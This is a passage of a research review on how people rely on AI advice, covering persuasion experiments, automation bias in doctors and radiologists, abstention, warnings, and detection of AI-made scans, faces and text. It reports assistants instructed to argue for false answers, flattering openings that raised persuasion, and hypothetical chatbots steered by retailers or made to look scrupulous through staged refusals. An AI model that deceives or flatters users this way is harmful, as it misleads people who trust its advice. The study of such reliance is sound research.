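True answers had an advantage only in conversation. In the third experiment's groups without feedback, people who saw bare hints were no more likely to adopt a true answer than a false one (25 percent compared with 32 percent). One explanation is that a false answer is harder to defend under questioning. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The right answer is day 9, since one more doubling fills the jar, but the assistant had to argue for day 5. GPT-4.5 gave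 up the false answer in 54 percent of these conversations.

Across all the experiments, models abandoned 8 percent of the falsehoods they had to defend, but only 1 of 1,467 true answers. Excluding these conversations reduces the overall truth advantage to just short of statistical significance, although it remains clear among confident people. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough puzzle and five others by then, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up on the remaining questions too. If newer models defend false positions more consistently, users will lose one way of detecting falsehoods.

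In the fourth experiment, arguing for the true answer helped GPT-5 less than it helped human advisers. Humans succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time. The difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant, so the trend is only suggestive. The true answer was also usually the one the model would have given to a neutral question, so the models may argue better for answers their training favours. If so, a model trained towards a falsehood might lose the advantage.

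The odds that the assistant would persuade a participant were also about 2.5 times as high when its opening message complimented them, even after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had begun the conversation. Flattery was not assigned at random, so it may not have caused the difference, and GPT-5 persuaded people well while flattering them much less than GPT-4.5 did. Participants' self-rated expertise in physics, logic and probability predicted how accurate they were at the start but did not detectably protect them. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", so this result applies to students who had taken a course or two, and professionals may differ.

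### Mistaken or misleading

After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead. Both scales ran from 1 to 7:

| Assistant | How often it was wrong | Mistaken | Instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Mixed | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Unhelpful | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

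With feedback, people had a good idea of how often the assistant was wrong but almost no idea why. Jones and colleagues had instructed it to argue for the false answers, and it could have answered correctly without those instructions, so the falsehoods were deliberate in every group that encountered them. The one exception was in the third experiment, where people who talked to the unhelpful assistant without feedback rated it as more deceptive than other people rated the helpful one.

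Their uncertainty was partly reasonable. A system that guessed between two answers would be wrong four times in a row about one time in 16, so the unhelpful assistant's record was some evidence that it was misleading people on purpose. But many of the questions rest on common misconceptions, and an honest system that shared them could have failed all four. Participants had also been told in the consent form that the study involved some deception, which should have made them more suspicious than they would be at home.

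Feedback on right and wrong answers told people only whether a system was unreliable, not whether it was working against them. Someone who believes that an assistant is merely weak at physics will check its physics and go on trusting its advice about which laptop to buy. But if a retailer has instructed it to favour certain products, the laptop advice needs checking. A user could learn more by putting the same question to another system that has no stake in the answer.

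These experiments probably overstate reliance in some ways. The first three used American undergraduates, and nobody earned money for a correct answer, so participants had little reason to argue with a plausible adviser. Jones and colleagues also measured beliefs immediately afterwards. In other ways the setting favoured the user, because feedback was immediate, always correct and specific to the advice just given. All five conversations took place in one session, and people who use one assistant for months may learn from slower and vaguer signs. The difference between feedback and no feedback is the firmest result, since the third experiment randomly assigned people to each and confirmed what the first two had found.

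### Money and immediate feedback

Other experiments did pay people for being right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate reasoning. They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator to assist one's reasoning. Their three preregistered experiments gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the cognitive reflection test.

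*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, some participants worked on puzzles alone and others could open a chatbot if they wished. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. People working alone solved about 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 percent of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and about 31 percent of those it was set to answer incorrectly.

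The 31 percent includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. They opened it a little over half of the time, and then followed more than 90 percent of its right answers and about 80 percent of its wrong ones. So when it gave them a wrong answer, they were right at most about 20 percent of the time. Some of them would have failed those puzzles anyway, since people may be more likely to ask for help with a puzzle they can't do. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence, even when its answers were wrong.

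In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered half of 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Those participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the other half, but they still accepted most of it. Because they received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which one helped. Feedback seems more likely, because it made people more selective in the Jones experiments without any payment, while Claude misled many people in the quiz even though they were paid for right answers. Dolan does not report how much correct advice people rejected once they had feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from rejecting more advice of every kind.

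In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy overall, and people still relied heavily on the chatbot. Those who trusted the technology more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking rejected them more often, and such people also resisted persuasion better in the Jones experiments. Thinking hard helps with these puzzles because anyone who works through the steps can find the mistake, but it helps less against an invented statistic.

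### Warnings

Every participant in Jones and colleagues' experiments read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically about its advice. Chatbot companies print much the same notice under the text box. With this warning and no feedback, participants who were unsure still followed the adviser 89 percent of the time when it had always been wrong. The experiments had no group without the warning, so it may have had some effect, but it did not enable people to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

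A general warning cannot easily do that, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. In a constructed example, a system answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 90 right. A user follows 90 percent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. She gets 81 questions right by following good advice and 1 by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 82. A stern warning makes her follow only 70 percent of the answers. She now rejects 3 wrong answers instead of 1, but also 27 right ones instead of 9, so her total falls to 66. The warning would help if the system were wrong most of the time, but when the system is usually right, it mainly causes underreliance.

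A warning can work better if it appears when something is wrong. In Li and colleagues' study of compromised assistants, people reported problems more often after an alert that interrupted them than after a general notice, though some of those reports may have been false alarms. A system's own expressions of doubt can also act as a warning. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which statements such as "I'm not sure" reduced overreliance when people were looking up information. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also had less confidence in answers with that wording.

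Doubt of this kind is useful to the extent that it is greater for wrong answers than for right ones. That is a reasonable aim when the system's errors are unintended. But a system instructed to mislead can word its answers so that the right ones raise more doubt than the wrong ones, and users who have learned to rely on its wording would then be worse off than those who ignored it.

### Systems that decline to answer

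A system can also decline to give advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call *abstention*. This removes some wrong advice, but it could also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this second effect with 455 people who made eight decisions about imaginary finances, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI system's advice and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they had been right.

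One group received advice on all eight decisions. For the other, the system displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four, and the instructions had explained that it would speak when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation for a good option other than the one they had chosen. The table shows how often they accepted it:

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
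|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30 percent or so) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, though not significantly so. The difference between the two groups' responses was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to lower mental effort, because the experts had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement.

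Another possible explanation is that experts who received two needless second opinions stopped listening. Where the system stayed silent for one group, it recommended another good option to the other group, even to people who had already chosen well. Removing these second opinions might have worked as well as silence.

All of the advice in this experiment was right, so the experiment measures underreliance and cannot show whether abstention protects anyone from a falsehood. It also measures underreliance imperfectly, because a person who had already picked one good option lost nothing by refusing the other.

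The researchers chose the silent decisions at random. Participants believed that the system held back when it had little to add, and the experts then trusted its remaining advice more, although the advice was no better than before. A company could therefore make a chatbot look scrupulous by having it decline a few harmless questions, and the users most confident in their own judgement might be the ones who trust it more as a result. The extra trust would be justified if the developer tied abstention to real uncertainty. However, some of the earlier research that Wolczynski and colleagues review found that people dislike refusals made on safety grounds, so silence without a clear reason may frustrate them rather than raise their trust.

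### Using an AI system to check the news

An AI system can also protect people by checking claims that reach them from elsewhere. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for four weeks to see whether such help teaches people to spot misinformation on their own. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged it again. At the end of each session, they judged new items without the AI.

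With the system's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. People changed their answer in 81 percent of conversations when their first judgment was wrong, and almost always kept it when it was right. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items that people mistook for real.

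This figure compares judgements made just after using the system in the last session with those made just after using it in the first. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* instead describes it as a decline from performance before the study started. A better test of lasting skill is how accurate people were at the start of each session, before they had any help. That accuracy fell by 6.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence explains part of the larger drop, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

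The study also had no group that judged the news for a month without an AI system. Boredom could have lowered accuracy by the last session, especially at the end of a 40-minute sitting. The study gives good evidence that the conversations did not improve people's ability to spot fake news, but much weaker evidence that they reduced it. About a quarter of participants moved from scepticism to saying that the system had taught them to recognise false information, though the group as a whole had not improved.

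Experience with the system seems to have made people more accepting of it. By a count of keywords, the share of their messages that expressed agreement rose from 20.9 percent in the first session to 28.5 percent in the last. This was sensible, because the researchers had tested the system on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it misjudged, so it was always right. The experiment therefore cannot show how people respond when the system is wrong. Danry's earlier study, in which GPT-3's false explanations made people believe false headlines, suggests that they would often follow it.

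When the system asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer, participants tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better on them alone afterwards. In MIT News, Danry contrasts AI systems that "tell" with those that "ask", and describes the choice as a trade-off between speed and effort. Guiding questions could plausibly help, since people who have to find the flaw in a story themselves get practice at it. But the researchers compared some 20 conversational habits without assigning any of them at random, and the link between guiding questions and later accuracy was modest (a correlation of 0.29). Researchers would need an experiment that compares systems that ask with systems that tell, and includes some wrong answers from both, to learn whether such practice protects people when the system itself is the source of the falsehood.

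## Specialists asked to recognise AI-made material in their own field

Most participants in recognition tests are members of the public who know the material only casually. Specialists might do better, because a radiologist knows what real lungs look like and an artist knows how paint behaves, but they may still be unfamiliar with what AI systems produce in their field.

### Radiologists and synthetic scans

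The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists from six countries. In one part, the researchers mixed real X-rays with X-rays generated by GPT-4o. They asked the radiologists to rate the images' technical quality, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41 percent) identified AI-generated images without prompting. Once told that some images were synthetic, the radiologists labelled 75 percent correctly on average.

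Individual radiologists scored between 58 and 92 percent on the GPT-4o images. Years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, did not predict accuracy, but radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did significantly better than the others. That makes sense because many signs of a fake were in the skeleton, including overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures.

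Skill at interpreting scans seems to be separate from the ability to tell whether AI made them. JUCM, a journal of urgent-care medicine, reports that the same radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 percent accurate on both real and synthetic X-rays. If someone added a fake X-ray of a fracture to a patient's record, a skilled radiologist would probably see the fracture and wrongly conclude that the patient had one.

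Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones. The generators made half of the synthetic X-rays from a written description alone. For the other half, they also received a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. The radiologists wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of the real X-rays. The d′ values below are calculated from the pooled rates:

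| Generator and method | Synthetic X-rays caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, description only | 63.5% | 1.78 |
| GPT-image-2, description only | 48.7% | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a real X-ray | 37.8% | 1.12 |
| GPT-image-2, with a real X-ray | 30.2% | 0.91 |

The radiologists had genuine skill but leaned strongly towards answering "real". Although 80 percent of the images were synthetic, they called only about 38 percent synthetic. Wang and colleagues had not told them the proportion, and this leaning would be sensible in a hospital, where nearly every scan is real. A fake made from a real X-ray is probably harder to spot because it keeps the patient's irregular anatomy, which a generator tends to smooth out.

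Synthetic brain scans based on real ones have also fooled specialists. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a model converted patients' standard MRI scans into other types of MRI image. Two experienced neuroradiologists judged 19 percent of the synthetic images and 17 percent of the real ones to be synthetic, so they essentially could not tell them apart. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated real brain scans as only marginally more realistic than AI-made ones.

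Gastroenterologists did somewhat better with colonoscopy images, reaching 61.2 percent accuracy in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, with no significant difference between levels of training. They easily spotted images from CycleGAN, which had visible flaws, but had trouble with those from diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise.

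None of these medical studies reports how lay people scored on the same images. The results show that specialists can be fooled, but not that medical knowledge is useless for this task, because people with no medical training might have done much worse.

### Artists

*Organic or Diffused* (2024), a study of art, compared specialists with lay people. Non-artists could not tell human art from AI-generated images. Professional artists were more accurate and more confident, and a group of experts did best. The experts used their knowledge of materials and technique to find mistakes that a professional would have avoided and details that were physically impossible.

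Recognising AI-generated art is the clearest case in which knowing the subject seems to help. However, artists may also have seen more AI-generated art than other people, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of knowing about art. The clues artists use may also have become less useful since 2024 if image generators now make fewer mistakes.

Some studies use specialists' work without testing whether specialists can recognise AI-made material. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people could rarely tell ChatGPT's replies to couples' problems from therapists' replies. The 13 therapists in the study wrote replies but did not judge them, so the study does not show whether therapists could tell the difference.

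### Editors who use language models

Some readers recognise AI-written text almost perfectly. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model had written the other half from the same headlines.

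In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, caught 57 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52 percent of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing caught 93 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of article apart, was about 3.3, compared with about 0.1 for the other four. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

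Results on the first batch overstate how well such people generally do, because the researchers chose the five partly by their scores on it. One had stood out in a pilot study. To find the other four, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people who edited or wrote for a living, often used language models and had edited AI-written text. Five of the ten passed a screening test of five difficult articles, and four of those five then scored at least 90 percent on the full batch. The screening test was rough, since someone who is right 80 percent of the time would fail it about one time in four. Even so, six of the ten did not qualify despite having the right background.

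The later batches are a fairer test because they used new articles. The table gives averages calculated from the five readers' individual scores:

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught | Human articles called AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% |
| o1-Pro | 79.3% | 3.3% |
| o1-Pro, told to sound human | 74.0% | 7.3% |

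The readers' most common clue was vocabulary, which 53 percent of their explanations mentioned. They looked for words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, unusually perfect grammar, quotations that all sounded alike and a lack of surprises. The four unsuccessful readers made the plausible mistakes of suspecting any fancy word or neutral tone and thinking that people wrote more grammatically than AI systems do.

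Paraphrasing did not remove these clues. GPT-4o rewrote its articles one sentence at a time, yet 88 percent of the explanations for the paraphrased articles mentioned AI vocabulary, compared with 70 percent for the originals. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues compiled the readers' clues into a guide and told o1-Pro to avoid everything in it. The model still left some signs, such as using titles like "Dr." much more often than human journalists did.

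Russell and colleagues emphasise the majority vote of their five readers, which was right about 299 of the 300 articles, but a person reading alone can do much worse. One of the five treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. This reader caught only 17 percent of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to sound human, of which the other four caught 93 percent on average. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake when they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. All the models in Russell and colleagues' study date from 2024, so it is unclear how well their readers would do against current models.

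### People with exceptional face recognition

*Super-recognisers* score far above average on tests of recognising and matching real faces. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 of them with 89 motivated volunteers of more ordinary ability. Each person judged 200 faces, half of them AI-generated. Super-recognisers were right 57.3 percent of the time and the volunteers 50.7 percent, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026). *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that some of the volunteers did better than some super-recognisers.

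The super-recognisers' advantage seems to come from noticing faces that look too average. Dunn and colleagues used face-recognition software to place each face on a mathematical map, with the most typical faces near the centre. AI-generated faces were closer to the centre than real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI-generated the nearer it was to the centre. The other participants showed no such pattern and tended instead to assume that older-looking faces were real.

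Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised their accuracy significantly, while pooling the other participants' answers did not. Voting cancels random mistakes, but it cannot help when the group's members have no useful information.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether short training would help. They showed some participants examples of common flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then gave them ten practice faces with feedback. This took about five minutes. Different people took the test with and without training:

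| Group | Untrained: AI faces caught | Untrained: d′ | Trained: AI faces caught | Trained: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 0.02 | 64% | 0.74 |
| People recruited online | 31% | −0.49 | 51% | −0.07 |

The negative d′ for untrained ordinary participants means that they called real faces fake more often than they called AI-generated faces fake. The synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Training removed this illusion but did not make them better than guessing. Untrained super-recognisers were also only guessing, so their advantage over untrained ordinary participants was that they did not see the synthetic faces as more real.

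Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers do not rely on flaws in the images, because lessons about flaws helped them about as much as they helped other people. Super-recognisers who were already using flaws should have improved less. The inference is reasonable, but super-recognisers might also learn what to look for more quickly, in which case they could have improved as much as other people even if they were already using flaws.

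Super-recognisers' ability to detect AI-generated faces may be declining as generators improve. According to Gray and colleagues, Dunn's team used faces from StyleGAN2, and super-recognisers did better than chance on them. They did no better than chance on faces from the later StyleGAN3. StyleGAN3 dates from 2021, so these results may overstate people's ability to detect faces from current systems.

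Lessons about overall appearance may last longer than lessons about flaws. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* describes a 2026 study led by Amy Dawel, who also worked on *Too good to be true*. Her team taught people that AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real faces, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Their accuracy in spotting AI-generated faces almost doubled. This is probably the share of AI-generated faces they caught, since doubling an overall accuracy of about 50 percent would make them almost perfect. The article does not report how often trainees called real faces fake, so some of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to call any face fake.

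### Exposure to AI output or knowledge of the subject

Russell and colleagues' results suggest that experience with AI-written text matters more than experience with writing. Three of the four unsuccessful readers worked with text (a writer, a transcriber and editor, and an English tutor who was also a copywriter and author) but had little or no experience with language models. The fourth worked in finance and used them every day, but not for writing. The five successful readers all worked with text or language and also used language models for writing.

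Neither a background in writing nor exposure to AI seems to have been enough alone, but only one person had the exposure without the background. The study also cannot show that exposure produced the skill of recognising AI text. The successful readers may have been unusually attentive before they used a chatbot, and six of the ten recruits did not show the skill despite their exposure.

Experience with some AI models can help people recognise text from a model they have never used. Three of the successful readers had no experience with Claude but still identified at least 97 percent of its articles as AI-written. A fourth, who relied heavily on a list of typical ChatGPT words, identified 80 percent.

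With faces, casual exposure to AI images may be worse than none. Dawel told Gilbert that many people think they can spot AI-generated faces because they have played with ChatGPT or DALL·E, whose pictures are less realistic than those from the most advanced face generators. Gray and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues in which some participants first looked at faces labelled as synthetic. Their accuracy was around 60 percent, not significantly better than the 51 percent accuracy of participants who had seen no examples.

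The medical studies fit the exposure hypothesis, but none tests it by comparing radiologists who had seen different numbers of synthetic scans. Senior radiologists have seen far more real scans than junior ones, but perhaps no more synthetic ones, which would explain why seniority made no difference. The better performance of bone specialists and artists suggests instead that detailed knowledge of the subject helps.

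The evidence best supports the view that familiarity with AI output and expertise in the field both help people recognise AI-made material. Someone with both can compare an item with AI output they have studied and with normal human work or a normal body. To separate the two influences, researchers could recruit radiologists and lay people, randomly assign half of each group to study labelled synthetic scans, and then test everyone on new scans.

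### False accusations

The successful readers' clues also appear in human writing. When they wrongly called a human article AI-generated, 31 percent of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". The reader who relied on ChatGPT's vocabulary wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch. This reader may have begun to suspect ordinary words when ChatGPT's usual ones were missing.

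A constructed example shows what such mistakes could cost. Suppose that students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI systems wrote 100, and that readers perform as they did in Russell and colleagues' study. The rates for unsuccessful readers come from the first batch and the others from all five. Pangram is a commercial detection program that did about as well as the panel:

| Who judges the essays | AI essays caught, of 100 | Honest students accused, of 900 |
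|---|---|---|
| One of the unsuccessful readers | 57 | about 470 |
| One of the successful readers | 87 | 50 |
| Pangram | 99 | 24 |
| Majority vote of the five successful readers | 99 | 0 |

Even with a single successful reader, more than a third of the accusations would be false. The panel of five readers voted correctly on all 150 human articles, but a panel with a true error rate of 2 percent would do the same about one time in 20. With a 2 percent error rate, the panel would accuse 18 honest students. The study covered only professionally edited articles, and students' writing may be easier or harder to judge.

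Most people who judge essays have not passed a screening test like Russell and colleagues', and they may not know how unreliable their judgement is. The four unsuccessful readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the successful readers' 4.4. A teacher's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a student cheated.

The mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same people. A student who likes the word "crucial" could be accused by every teacher who has learned to distrust it, and a panel whose members all rely on that clue will vote the same way. Similarly, real people with unusually symmetrical or attractive faces can look as average as synthetic ones. Someone who learns to distrust such faces may reject more fake profiles but also more real people.

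## Professionals given wrong advice by an AI system

A radiologist seldom has to decide whether a scan is fake, but she may well see an AI system's opinion beside a real one. To find out whether professional knowledge protects people from wrong advice, researchers have professionals judge cases with known answers and make the advice wrong on some of them. They compare the results with one of two baselines:

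- *No advice.* Professionals also judge the cases alone, either just before they see the advice or on another occasion. The difference shows how much harm the wrong advice did.
- *Right advice.* Professionals get right advice on other cases, or a second group gets it on the same ones. The difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

Suppose that doctors diagnose 65 percent of cases correctly alone, 80 percent with right advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no advice, but by 30 points compared with right advice. Some of the best-known figures use the second comparison.

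### Mammograms, aneurysms and wounds

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

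| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Moderate experience helped little in those cases, and even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, got more than half of them wrong.

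The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. The drops of 37 to 60 points therefore include any benefit from right suggestions as well as any harm from wrong ones. The system was right on all of the first 10 images but only 70 percent of the later ones. A system with 70 percent accuracy would get 10 in a row right only about 3 percent of the time, so the radiologists' trust was partly a sensible response to misleading evidence.

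Another radiology study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers checked brain scans, with and without AI annotations, for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI system had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 when they saw the false alarm. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

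Experience seems to have protected these readers completely but the mammogram readers only partly, possibly because specialists learn to recognise the harmless variations that resemble aneurysms, while a BI-RADS rating is a matter of degree and gives readers no such clear reason to reject a suggestion. But there were only nine readers in three groups, probably three in each, so one unusually stubborn expert could have produced much of the pattern.

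In a larger study, 223 physicians and nurses made 1,338 decisions about images of wounds. According to a summary of *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy, correct advice raised it tenfold, and the advice influenced decisions more than any characteristic of the clinician did. The tenfold figure presumably refers to the odds of a correct decision, since accuracy cannot rise tenfold from anything above 10 percent. A tenfold rise in the odds would raise accuracy from 50 to 91 percent.

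*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whatever the label said. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion. But an AI system can give the same wrong second opinion to every doctor who uses it.

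### Errors inserted into a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, that tested how doctors in Pakistan responded when a language model's written argument for a diagnosis was wrong. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o.

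The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group could read the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six. Three reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning:

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
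| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss in reasoning scores on the altered cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model.

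The result shows that the training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because no untrained doctors took part. It also doesn't show that doctors would have done better without the model, because the comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm. It gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from GPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence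 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light can distinguish bad advice from good, unlike a general notice that the system may be wrong. However, the trial combined it with the general accuracy figure, so the result cannot show which of the two helped. Inserted errors are also an easy test for this method, because nothing in particular would lead the other models to agree with an error that a researcher had written. Models trained on similar text may share one another's natural mistakes and show a green light for them.

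### Mistakes that a model made by itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that nobody had inserted. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. In this experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available Meta model. The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, including 3 still in specialist training and 20 with at least ten years of experience after it. Each answered 16 questions in the following steps:

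1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. She read CORA's answer and its sources.
3. She judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, whether or not she thought the answer was correct.
4. She kept or changed her own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time.

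These rates cover only cases in which the physician and CORA differed and one of them was right, so they measure how well physicians judged which advice to take. The average hides a large effect of the citations:

| Physician's response | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a mistake | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

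Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When most of the physicians who judged a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise. But paying attention to the sources also led them to give up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers seemed well supported, so the sources may not have caused all of this difference. A physician who already found a wrong answer plausible may have read its sources more generously, and a wrong answer that is nearly right will tend to have sources that seem to fit. The numbers in the second row are also small, but the gap between 92 and 35 percent is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

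A study can exaggerate the harm from wrong advice if it counts every match with that advice as overreliance. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung disease with and without a model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them (78 percent). Only 12 of those 93 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong, because the other 81 had also been wrong without the model.

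At most 39 of the 120 observations (120 − 81) could have had a right diagnosis without the model, so the 12 changes mean that the pathologists lost at least 31 percent of their right diagnoses. The dermatology physicians lost 35 percent. In both studies, professionals who were right when the model was wrong switched to a wrong diagnosis about a third of the time, or possibly somewhat more often in pathology.

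### Dermatologists compared with people judging art

Most of these studies tested only professionals, but *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from a study of professionals and a similar study of non-experts. The professionals were 223 dermatology practitioners with an average of 15.5 years of experience, who judged 24 skin cases. The 244 non-experts made 24 judgements about art. Participants in both studies answered first, saw AI advice and answered again. The advice was wrong on five of the 24 items.

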